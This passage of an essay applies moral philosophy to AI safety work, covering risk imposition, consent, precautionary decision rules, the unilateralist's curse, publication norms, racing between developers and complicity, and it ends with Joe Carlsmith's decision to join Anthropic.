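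A successful safety effort would change the course of the century and therefore who is born. Most philosophers who think an act harms someone only if she would otherwise have been better off conclude that the effort cannot harm a future person who would not exist without it, unless her life is worse than never being born. People who are never born because everyone has died have no complaint. On this view, safety workers must justify their actions mainly to people alive now, and the enormous number of possible future lives hardly matters.

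Unruh defends a broader account of harm, on which suffering harms even someone who would not otherwise have existed. On this account, a future person who lived in misery under an AI-backed dictatorship would have a complaint against those whose work helped bring it about. But it is hard to say whether the work raised her prior risk, since she would not have existed without it. For ordinary acts, such as driving to the supermarket, Unruh answers that the act is as likely to prevent a future person's death as to cause it. Someone who knows how their project could strengthen a dictator can give that answer only by also showing that the project makes dictatorship less likely in some other way.

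### Fair exchange and consent

Lower risk may not be enough to justify endangering people who have no part in the arrangement. Sven Ove Hansson's *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. If that right had no exceptions, nobody could drive. Hansson therefore accepts putting someone at risk if the risk belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, drivers endanger each other, but each benefits from using the roads.

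AI developers and the public do not exchange risks like this. A farmer in Malawi puts nobody in San Francisco in comparable danger, gains little from a chatbot and would die with everyone else in a catastrophe. A charity that does safety research has a better case than a company, because the farmer gains as much as anyone from a lower risk and the charity makes no profit from endangering her. But Hansson requires that the system be fair as well as benefit her. It is hard to call a system fair when a few hundred people in rich countries choose which risks to take with her life and she has no way to object.

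The surgeon would ask for the patient's consent, but nobody can ask eight billion people. Even if someone could, a patient who refuses surgery decides only about her own life, while a person who vetoed the hypothetical effort would keep everyone else at a 10% risk. People who wanted the effort could object that they had not consented to that either. Any choice, including doing nothing, imposes a risk on somebody who objects to it.

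When an action would put people at risk for their own sake, governments decide for everyone through elected bodies. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments that moved genes between organisms, and some scientists feared that it might release a new disease. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the more dangerous experiments and appointed a board of residents, most of them without scientific training, to study the risks. The board heard evidence from both sides for several months, and in early 1977 it recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, which the council made into law.

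The residents had not each consented, but people who shared their danger had heard the arguments and decided for them. That is a reasonable substitute for consent, and much more than anyone has offered for AI. But it left out people elsewhere, and a new disease would have spread beyond the city. No elected body represents everyone whom an AI catastrophe would kill. The president of the United States, for example, cannot accept a risk on behalf of a farmer in Malawi. National governments also have their own reasons to want a lead in the technology.

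Consent is easier to get for smaller risks. A company that wants to test a model against real computer networks can first ask the networks' owners, as professional security testers routinely do. The strangers in the AI Security Institute's test had not agreed to take part, and this was clear without a theory of hypothetical consent.

### Aid that harms bystanders

Famine relief, which Singer used to argue for a demanding duty to help, may also harm people it does not help. In "Poverty Is No Pond" (2011), the philosopher Leif Wenar argues that giving to the distant poor is much less like rescuing a drowning child than Singer suggests. The passer-by can see the child and check afterwards that she is breathing, whereas a donor sends money through a chain of organisations to a place she has never visited and learns about the results from people who want her to give again.

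Donated money may achieve nothing, and it may do damage. Free food can ruin local farmers, soldiers can steal supplies, a charity's salaries can draw nurses away from public clinics, and a government that lives on foreign money has less need to answer to its citizens. Wenar thought that donors could seldom know how much good or harm a particular gift would do, but he did not conclude that people should stop giving.

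Humanitarian aid has sometimes done severe harm. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed refugee camps in Zaire that the organisers of the killing controlled. The killers took some of the supplies and used the camps to regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left in protest, while other agencies stayed because the camps also held hundreds of thousands of people who would otherwise have gone without food and medicine.

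Ex ante justification is much less useful here than in the invented AI example. A charity cannot tell a farmer who lost his market to free grain that the grain was in his interest, unless he was likely to need it himself in some other year. Like the man on the ventilator, he bears a danger created by helping somebody else, so giving extra weight to harm counts in his favour. The ill man who loses his chance of a cure because of an AI campaign is in a similar position.

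Defenders of aid reply that Wenar's worries apply mostly to particular kinds of aid. In a 2019 reply to Larry Temkin, another philosopher with doubts about aid, MacAskill argued that the best-known critics are thinking mainly of aid from one government to another. He added that even they tend to accept that some health programmes, such as the one that wiped out smallpox, did great good. A review of randomised trials found that insecticide-treated mosquito nets cut deaths among young children by about 17%. A donor who worries about harm can therefore choose a programme with evidence of this kind instead of giving up on aid.

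Better still, researchers have measured effects on bystanders. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues studied a charity that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya, in villages chosen at random. The money could have hurt neighbours who received nothing by driving up prices. They reported in 2022 that prices hardly rose and that households without a grant also became better off, because recipients spent the money locally. This does not answer Wenar's point about governments that depend on foreign money, because a study of a few hundred villages could not detect that effect.

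The evidence from Kenya came from comparing villages with many grants to villages with few. Nobody can compare a world in which OpenAI's researchers developed RLHF with one in which they did not. Safety workers who fear that they are harming bystanders can still measure some effects, such as how often a test reaches a stranger's computer, but they have no similar way to find out whether they have made a race worse.

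## Precaution when acting and holding back are both dangerous

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a new chemical even when they cannot yet measure what it does to people or wildlife. Many of them appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. It grew partly out of cases such as asbestos, in which officials waited for proof until it was too late to prevent much of the harm. The principle seems to suit AI, since nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, but it is not obvious which choice is the cautious one. A safety effort may raise the danger, and holding back leaves people exposed to the danger that already exists.

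### Weak and strong precaution

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is stronger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports that the statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. The statement also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

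In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the principle gives no direction, because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A ban on one pesticide, for instance, may lead farmers to use a more poisonous one, so the principle forbids both the pesticide and the ban. Sunstein thinks the weak form avoids this problem only by being trivial, since no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking precautions.

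Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that most versions apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are seldom equal. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon, for example, compares the worst cases in climate policy. Governments that take unnecessary precautions waste money, but if they take none, warming may make survival on Earth very difficult or even impossible.

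This reply is much weaker for AI safety work, because the worst result of a safety effort is the same catastrophe the effort was meant to prevent. Sunstein's objection is therefore more serious here than in most of the environmental cases he devised it for.

### Consistent and proportionate precaution

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, tries to answer both halves of the objection. He thinks the weak form has content because it rules out any decision method that stalls whenever scientists are uncertain. A usable rule must then specify how bad a harm has to be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what to do about it. One version of the principle is "If an activity might cause irreversible harm, ban it." Another is "If some scientific evidence shows that an activity will cause irreversible harm, use an alternative where feasible."

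Steel adds that a precaution must be proportionate to the threat, which he divides into two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to recommend a precaution does not also count against it. Efficiency requires choosing, from the precautions that pass the consistency test, the one with the fewest drawbacks. For example, if no version could consistently recommend invading Iraq in 2003, the principle cannot justify that war, however frightening the threat seemed.

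Steel rejects several quicker replies to Sunstein. One is to ignore threats below some fixed level of evidence, but the contradiction returns when the evidence that the precaution itself does harm also reaches that level. Another, from Per Sandin, is to judge a precaution only against the danger it addresses. On this view, giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, even if it promotes resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to leave a plausible and serious harm out of the decision. Saying that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help doesn't solve the problem either, because a government that regulates is also acting and may do harm. The same is true of someone who launches a safety effort.

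The invented effort has a 60% chance of cutting everyone's risk of death from AI from 10% to 8% and a 40% chance of raising it to 12%. We can use it to test whether a version of the precautionary principle is consistent. One version would forbid any choice that might leave the danger higher than another choice would. This version fails because it forbids both acting and holding back. Another version would forbid a choice only if it would probably leave the danger higher. Holding back has a 60% chance of doing so and acting has a 40% chance, so this version recommends the effort and doesn't also forbid it.

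That is a coherent answer to Sunstein, but it depends on knowing the odds. If the chance of success lies somewhere between 40% and 70%, this version forbids acting at the low end of the range and holding back at the high end. It also leaves out the size of the two effects. If backfire raised the risk to 14%, this version would still recommend the effort, although the average risk would then be 10.4%. Comparing average risks could fix this, but precaution would then amount to the expected-value test, and people turn to the principle mostly because they cannot do that calculation.

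### Choosing the best worst case

Maximin is a rule in decision theory that doesn't require probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the encyclopedia's example, one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on events, and the other is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. This looks absurd if the bad event has a 1% chance.

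Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that the rule is reasonable only in special circumstances, and he offered this restricted form as the core of the precautionary principle. He took his conditions from John Rawls's work on justice:

- nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure;
- the people deciding care little for gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees;
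- the options that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic, so nobody has to guard against every disaster that someone can imagine.

Gardiner thinks that buying insurance fits these conditions, and that disputes about climate change are largely about whether it fits them too. Steel objects that the conditions make the choice easy. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, many other rules give the same advice, so such cases do little to show what to do when precautions require large sacrifices or are unreliable. *There is no core to precaution (2009)* argues that a few practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does.

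The hypothetical effort does not meet Gardiner's conditions. Its odds are known, and cutting the risk by two percentage points would prevent 160 million expected deaths, a gain no one could care little about. Most importantly, holding back doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, since everyone still faces a 10% risk of death.

### How the description of the outcomes changes the verdict

Someone might still apply maximin to the effort without Gardiner's conditions. If she compares levels of risk, the worst case is a 12% risk if she acts and a 10% risk if she holds back, so she should hold back under maximin. If she compares survival with death, the worst case is the same for both options, since everyone may die whether or not she acts, and maximin permits either.

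The two calculations describe the same effort but differ because maximin discards probabilities, and the description determines which ones. When she treats a 12% risk of death as an outcome, she keeps that probability and discards only the 60% and 40%, whereas treating death itself as the outcome discards all the probabilities. She can also get other verdicts by adding detail. If the worst case of acting is that everyone dies a few years sooner than they otherwise would have, the rule favours holding back again.

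A related rule, minimax regret, chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake shows that it can conflict with maximin. Adding iron to the lake may save it, may be unnecessary or may fail, and in every case it will harm animals that drink there. Suppose that losing the lake counts as −12 and harming the animals as −5. The worst result of adding iron is −17, against −12 for doing nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. But adding iron can fall short of the best choice by at most 5, while doing nothing falls short by 7 if the iron would have worked, so minimax regret favours adding it. For the invented effort, minimax regret does not favour either option, because acting and holding back could each fall short of the best choice by two points.

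Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a less extreme form of caution that gives extra weight to worse outcomes without ignoring better ones. In her example, unrestricted carbon emissions give future people a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of a benefit worth 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of the same disaster to 1% but gives up the benefit. Maximin ranks the two policies equally because they have the same worst case. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected value, at −25 against −100, but a person who gives enough extra weight to worse outcomes prefers the limit.

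One of Buchak's methods for adding such weight squares the probability of the better of two outcomes and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. Applied to levels of risk, this reduces the effort's 60% chance of success to 36%, so the weighted risk is 0.36 × 8% + 0.64 × 12% = 10.56%, which is worse than the 10% risk without the effort. Applied to survival, the same method favors the effort, because its 90.4% chance of survival is weighted at 81.7%, compared with 81% for the 90% chance without it.

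| Rule | Comparing levels of risk | Comparing survival and death |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Hold back | No verdict |
| Minimax regret | No verdict | No verdict |
| Ordinary average | Act | Act |
| Buchak's extra weight, using squares | Hold back | Act |

Survival and death seem better outcomes to compare than levels of risk, at least if everyone would live or die together. People care about a 12% risk because it makes death more likely, and survivors lose little by having once faced a 12% risk instead of an 8% one. If the outcomes are survival and death, a known 60% chance of success gives even a very cautious person no reason to hold back, because the attempt improves her chance of surviving, and she prefers that however much weight she gives to death.

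The argument changes if some outcomes are worse than death. An effort might lower the risk of extinction but slightly raise the chance of a future full of suffering, which is what worried MichaelStJules about some safety research. If that future were impossible without the effort, maximin would rule out the effort, however small the chance. If it were possible anyway, maximin would not favor either option, since both would have the same worst case. Buchak's method is more sensible because it would weigh the chance of that future against the lives saved, but the result would depend on how much extra weight she gave to the worst outcome.

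Buchak also argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She bases this on cases like that of a carpool driver whose back seatbelts are broken. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them, but not to arrive late because he was fixing the belts. Safety workers choose for billions of people whose attitudes to risk they don't know. Buchak does not count maximin as reasonable, however, since it gives no weight to the chance of anything better than the worst outcome.

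### Three kinds of caution

A person who is uneasy about launching a risky safety effort may fear the worst outcome, dislike acting on unclear odds, or fear making things worse herself. People often call all three precaution, but they can lead to different choices. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates the first two. Some people focus on the worst case because they cannot assign precise probabilities and so assume unfavourable ones. Others would give extra weight to worse outcomes even if they knew the exact probabilities.

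The usual illustration of people's dislike of unclear odds uses two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. If drawing a particular colour wins $100, many people prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour it is. The second urn cannot contain fewer balls of both colours, so their preference must come from not knowing the odds.

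Economists model dislike of unclear odds by taking a range of probabilities and giving some weight to the least favourable one and the rest to the most favourable. If the effort's chance of success lies between 40% and 70%, the average risk lies between 10.4% and 9.2%, compared with 10% from doing nothing. Someone who put more than two-thirds of the weight on the least favourable odds would hold back, and someone who put less would go ahead. A strong enough dislike of unclear odds therefore supports holding back in this case, provided that the risk of doing nothing is itself clear.

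Estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously, so a person who holds back also faces unknown odds. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) make this point about all work to prevent human extinction. Nobody knows how much extinction risk we face, and they see no particular reason to think that trying to reduce it makes the total more uncertain. Dislike of unclear odds therefore gives a person a general reason to do nothing only if what bothers her is uncertainty about the effect of her own work, rather than about the world's fate.

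She can find out whether she fears the worst outcome or fears causing it by imagining that somebody else has already launched the invented effort and only she can cancel it. The risk will be 8% or 12% if she leaves it running and 10% if she cancels it. Someone determined to avoid 12% would cancel, but someone afraid of making things worse herself would leave it running, because cancelling has a 60% chance of raising the risk above what it would have been. The second person would refuse either to launch the effort or to stop it, although the possible results for everyone else are the same in both situations.

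### Caring about one's own difference

Greaves and colleagues examine the wish behind that second attitude. They take benevolence to mean preferring whatever makes the world better. Many people who want to do good focus instead on how big a difference they make themselves, which can lead them to prefer a worse outcome. In one example, Jon hears of a landslide in the next town. If it is mild, he will save two people and one will die. If it is severe, he will save six and 14 will die. Jon hopes it is severe because he will save more people, which is plainly not benevolent.

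Jon's wish does no harm, because he cannot choose the size of the landslide. Problems arise when a person dislikes risk in the size of her own contribution. Greaves and colleagues show this with a coin toss. The numbers below, which are slightly simplified, measure how good the world ends up.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

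Option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and option B gives it an even chance of 10 or 21, so B is better. But A adds exactly 10 to whatever would have happened otherwise, while B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. Someone willing to give up half a point on average to be sure of making a difference would choose A, even though its prospects for the world are worse.

Disliking the risk of achieving nothing can also lead a group to a worse outcome. Suppose that Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. The risky one saves four lives or none, and exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed. If each man dislikes the risk of achieving nothing, and the harm is small enough, both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do the harm twice, when two risky projects would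 certainly have saved four lives and done no harm. Greaves and colleagues blame the men's preferences for this, since neither man has made a mistake about the facts.

Real safety projects are not linked so conveniently, and many of them would fail for the same reasons, so the coin toss is more relevant. The effort has a 1.2% chance of saving everyone and a 0.8% chance of killing everyone who would otherwise have lived. Someone who holds back only because she dreads the 0.8% is choosing a 90% chance that everyone lives over a 90.4% chance. By the standard of Greaves and colleagues, she is not acting out of concern for the people at risk, though she may sincerely believe she is.

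Greaves and colleagues consider a defence of such preferences based on the wish for a meaningful life. A donor who pays for malaria nets may be able to look back on hundreds of children who grew up because of her. Someone who works to prevent extinction will almost certainly make no difference, and may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues find this motive understandable but doubt that it is coherent. If the donor wanted her life to have meaning because it was devoted to helping others, she cannot get that meaning by choosing what helps them less.

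This seems right about projects that may achieve nothing, which Greaves and colleagues mostly discuss. Holding back is easier to defend when a project may backfire. Greaves and colleagues do not claim that benevolence is the only moral consideration, and they contrast their cases with Bernard Williams's story of Jim, whom a captain invites to shoot one prisoner so that the others will go free. Even people who think Jim should shoot usually feel that he has a strong reason not to, because he would be the one who killed a man. A safety worker who dreads backfire has a similar reason. Unlike Jon, who wants credit for a rescue, she may simply think that people have a stronger claim not to be killed by her than to be saved by her.

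If that is her reason, she is giving extra weight to harm she does, which is hardest to defend when the people she might kill are the same people she might save.

### Precaution on both sides of the AI debate

Supporters and opponents of restrictions on AI can both present themselves as cautious. Ethics Unwrapped, a business ethics programme at the University of Texas, discussed this in a post written around the time the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a new model in early 2025. The post describes the EU's AI Act as an application of the precautionary principle, and notes that the voluntary assurances American companies gave the Biden administration in 2023 have largely disappeared. Ethics Unwrapped doubts that the principle settles much, because restrictions could also cost lives by delaying advances such as new vaccines. Following Sunstein, it suggests that people drawn to precaution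 notice the losses a new technology may bring and overlook the benefits they would forgo without it.

Public arguments in 2025 and 2026 follow the same pattern, in that all sides want to prevent a bad outcome but disagree about which one matters most. OpenAI's training pause of September 2026 came close to the Wingspread rule, since the company had to be confident in new safeguards before it resumed. Karnofsky, speaking in July 2025, defended staying at the frontier on the grounds that less careful people would otherwise lead it. In President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins," the danger is losing to China.

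A rule that forbids fast development because it might end in disaster fails Steel's consistency test if a slowdown might hand the lead to a dictatorship, since the rule would then forbid the slowdown too. Amodei's combination of slower progress at home and limits on chips for China takes both dangers into account, unlike warnings only about Beijing or only about runaway machines. It is uncertain whether this combination would work, but it treats the side effects of a precaution as part of the problem.

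The argument from lost benefits deserves less weight than the argument from rivals. Ethics Unwrapped holds that nobody can currently judge whether it would be worse to suffer AI's harms or to forgo its benefits. That may be true of ordinary harms, such as lost jobs, but extinction is worse than a delay in finding new medicines, even though the delay would be fatal for some people who are ill now. The Rio Declaration's phrase "serious or irreversible" marks this difference, and Buchak's method counts the lost benefits while giving the catastrophe more weight. Neither can show whether a particular slowdown would make a catastrophe less likely.

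## Many helpers, each acting on their own judgment

Few safety efforts depend on one person's decision. Several foundations could pay for the same campaign, several laboratories could publish the same finding, and anyone with enough money could start another AI company. If each can go ahead without the others' agreement, the one most optimistic about the idea decides for everybody.

### The unilateralist's curse

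*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and any one of five groups could carry it out. All five want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly judging the project good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten groups that chance is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%.

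If each of the five groups has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, at least one is almost certain to carry it out. Letting everyone act alone therefore produces nearly all the good projects but too many of the bad ones. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the lot was worth. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

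The unilateralist's curse is worst for projects that are only somewhat harmful. In the mathematical version, each person's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error, usually no bigger than 1. A project with a true value of −1 looks good to about one person in six, so with four people there is an even chance that at least one will launch it. A project with a true value of −3 looks good to only one person in 740. AI safety efforts are often of the first kind, since informed people disagree about whether they help or harm.

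The 41% figure assumes the groups make mistakes independently, but people who worry about AI read many of the same essays and often know one another. If all five groups made exactly the same mistakes, the chance that somebody would go ahead would be 10%, as it is for one group, but their agreement would also be no stronger evidence than one group's opinion.

When any one participant can block a project, the curse is reversed, and good projects are stopped too often. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, can veto its resolutions. If a good project needs the approval of five groups, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it bad, the project has a 41% chance of being blocked. An agreement to slow AI development that required every leading country to sign would face this difficulty even if all the governments were sincere.

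### How a group can correct for it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who is acting for the common good, and who could launch or block a project alone, should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's overall bias. The most obvious way to remove that bias is to share evidence and reasons beforehand. This often fails, because the parties may not know who else is considering the project, and well-informed people can still disagree after a long discussion.

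Another way is for each group to adjust its own estimate. Suppose that each of five groups is right three times in four, and that a project is equally likely beforehand to be good or bad. A group that judges it good has odds of three to one in favour. But its decision makes a difference only if the other four stay out, and if they follow their own judgment, they stay out because they think the project is bad. Each of those four judgments divides the odds by three, which leaves odds of 27 to one against, so the group should hold back.

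*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that if every group reasoned like this, none would act, and their silence would no longer reveal what they thought. A group that liked the project would then have good reason to go ahead. The stable solution is for each group that likes the project to act only some of the time. In one example, 15 scientists, each right three times in four, must decide separately whether to write a paper that may be dangerous, and wrongly writing it is as bad as wrongly holding back. Each scientist who thinks the paper useful should write it about 15% of the time. The table shows the results.

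| How the 15 scientists decide | A harmful paper appears | A useful paper never appears |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own impression | 99% | almost 0% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Careful reasoning by each scientist removes more than half of the danger, but voting does far better because it uses all 15 opinions. Nobody would choose at random whether to publish, but the practical lesson is to set a higher bar for acting when many others could act and have not. A foundation that thinks a project has a 60% chance of helping should lower that figure if it learns that four well-informed foundations have turned the project down, unless they refused for an unrelated reason such as lack of money.

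The remaining way is for each person to accept the group's decision even when she disagrees, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow existing laws or hold a majority vote. If nobody can organise a vote, each person can imagine one and act only if she expects most of the others would approve. In 1974 American biologists agreed to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until they could discuss the risks together, and the following February a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines for resuming them.

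A vote limited to those able to carry out a project excludes people who decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A vote on AI among the frontier companies would leave out nearly everyone who thought the technology too dangerous to build, along with the billions of people it puts at risk.

The main objection is that many people in history have been right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might not have improved matters if everyone had always followed it. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a hypothetical vote that included the public. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that dissenters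 already face ridicule, lawsuits and lost promotions, so a further rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress.

Probably the best reply came from a reader of that essay, who argued that the curse assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that leaking was wrong. An engineer who finds that her company is hiding a dangerous fault is in Ellsberg's position, and her managers' disagreement should count for little. The principle has more force for a researcher whose colleagues share her aims, have nothing to gain by staying silent and still think she should not publish.

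### Publishing safety research

Publication fits the theory closely, because several groups often reach the same finding at about the same time, any of them can release it, and nobody can take it back. Interpretability researchers have argued about whether to publish since it became clear that their work could help people design more capable models. Publishing brings criticism, recruits and collaborators, and lets companies adopt a useful method. But most readers of machine learning conference papers care more about making models capable than about making them safe.

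Some of these researchers would publish nearly everything, since little interpretability work has yet helped anyone build a better model. Others want a closed community whose members share results and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. A middle position is to show a result to a few trusted colleagues first and share it more widely if it looks harmless. But a few findings probably account for most of the effect, good and bad, so a researcher who has published five harmless papers has learned little about the risk of publishing a sixth that explains something fundamental.

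Apollo Research (2023), which tests AI models for deception, adopted a version of the middle position. Every new project starts as secret, known only to selected people, and anyone who wants to share it more widely must make the case. The director normally decides, after consulting the staff who proposed the project. In high-stakes cases Apollo promises to consult outside experts so that it does not make "unilateral decisions". The secrecy rule prevents an employee from publishing on her own, but it does not stop another laboratory with the same finding, so it is the promise to consult outsiders that addresses the unilateralist's curse. Apollo kept the rule in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

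Frontier companies may have the reverse problem, where one reviewer's mistake can block useful research. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. If five people can each veto a useful safety paper, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it, 41% of such papers will be blocked. The reviewers may also have motives besides caution. A company might hold back a safety technique to keep an advantage over its rivals, or keep quiet about a problem because it has no solution to announce. The essay quotes a former OpenAI policy researcher who found it much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Most of its evidence is anecdotal, and it says that lack of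 time probably explains most of what stays unpublished. Still, outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding a finding to protect the public or its profits.

### Starting another AI company

Someone who founds an AI company out of fear of AI runs a larger risk of the same kind. Many people who feared AI could have started a company in the 2010s and chose not to. Those who did start one were the most convinced that their company would improve matters. Other founders have followed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, until then OpenAI's chief scientist, helped found Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build a safe AI system far more capable than people and to sell nothing until it has done so.

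The original model by Bostrom and colleagues does not quite fit someone founding an AI company, because it assumes that a project has the same value whoever carries it out and that only the first launch matters. A founder usually argues that her company would be safer than the others, and every new company adds to the competition. People tend to think well of their own carefulness, so she could easily be wrong. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race between two developers and finds that the one that thinks a catastrophe would be worse has the stronger reason to race, if it also believes it is safer than its rival. Fear of catastrophe makes each of them hurry, whereas a planner who cared about both would count the catastrophe as a loss to each and wait longer.

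A founder also stands to become rich, so the assumption that everyone is acting for the common good no longer holds. She cannot assume that other people's restraint reflects only a different honest opinion, or that her own enthusiasm is unbiased.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues in Britain. Britain then began its own bomb project. Rotblat later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

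As Rotblat discovered, the prediction that "someone else will do it" may be wrong, and acting on it can help to make it true. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a game in which two players each decide whether to start letting an AI system improve itself. Each does best by starting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. The table gives a version with invented numbers. A player gains 1 by being ahead and loses 1 by being behind, and both lose *r*, the expected harm from a catastrophe, if either starts.

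| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You start | −*r* | 1 − *r* |
| You hold back | −1 − *r* | 0 |

If *r* is 0.5, starting is better for you in both columns, and the two players end up with −0.5 each instead of 0. If *r* is 1.5, the result depends on what each player expects. Starting is better if your rival starts, since −1.5 is better than −2.5, but holding back is better if your rival holds back, since 0 is better than −0.5. A race then happens only because each player expects the other to start, and a credible agreement would end it. When the danger is this large, people who keep saying that somebody else will build the technology anyway help keep the race going.

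The numbers are based on the assumption that two such processes are no more dangerous than one, which the article itself calls extreme. If a second developer adds to the danger, it has less reason to join than the table suggests.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described an individual's version of the problem in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with much more zeal. If only the consequences matter, George should take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as just one more item to add up.

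The argument from replacement lowers a person's responsibility in some cases. If another applicant would do the same work equally well and equally soon, George's research does not bring the weapons any closer, and he is less to blame for their arrival than if he alone had made them possible. The argument is much weaker if his skills are rare, because the post might otherwise stay empty or go to someone less able. As with RLHF, being replaceable also reduces his credit for any good he does. Even a perfect substitute would not change what George himself does, which is why the arms trader cannot excuse himself by pointing to a less scrupulous competitor.

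The political philosopher Robert Goodin and Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, studied that last problem in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). A person is complicit, on their account, when she knowingly contributes to a wrong that somebody else commits. Her blame depends on:

- how bad the wrong is;
- how freely she acts, and how much she knows;
- how important her contribution is;
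- whether she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

She can be complicit even if her contribution was not essential, as long as it could have been had things gone a little differently. If someone else would have done the same thing in her place, that reduces her blame but does not remove it. Lepora and Goodin also hold that complicity can be the right choice. One of their cases is the refugee camps in Zaire, where aid workers knew they were helping killers as well as feeding families. Lepora and Goodin thought people in this position should recognise the wrong in what they do and weigh it honestly against the good.

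### Carlsmith's decision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025, after almost seven years there studying AI risk. He was to start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to write the document that describes the character and behaviour it wants Claude to have. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his decision. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing the catastrophe or playing an important part in it. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the medical and economic benefits do not justify the danger. In his view, the only workable justification for trying to build superintelligence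 is that somebody else otherwise will.

Carlsmith gives several reasons for joining Anthropic anyway. He has spent years thinking about the problems the document raises and believes he is especially suited to the work. He accepts that most of the danger probably comes from systems that disobey their instructions rather than from badly written instructions. But a system that follows its instructions too literally could also do terrible harm, and the document may matter in ways nobody has foreseen. He expects to learn a great deal from seeing a frontier company up close. He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can set standards, demonstrate dangers and support regulation. He feels worse when he imagines the present race without Anthropic, although he notes that one must also consider what its staff would be doing instead. He is "less sure" of all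 this than he would like to be.

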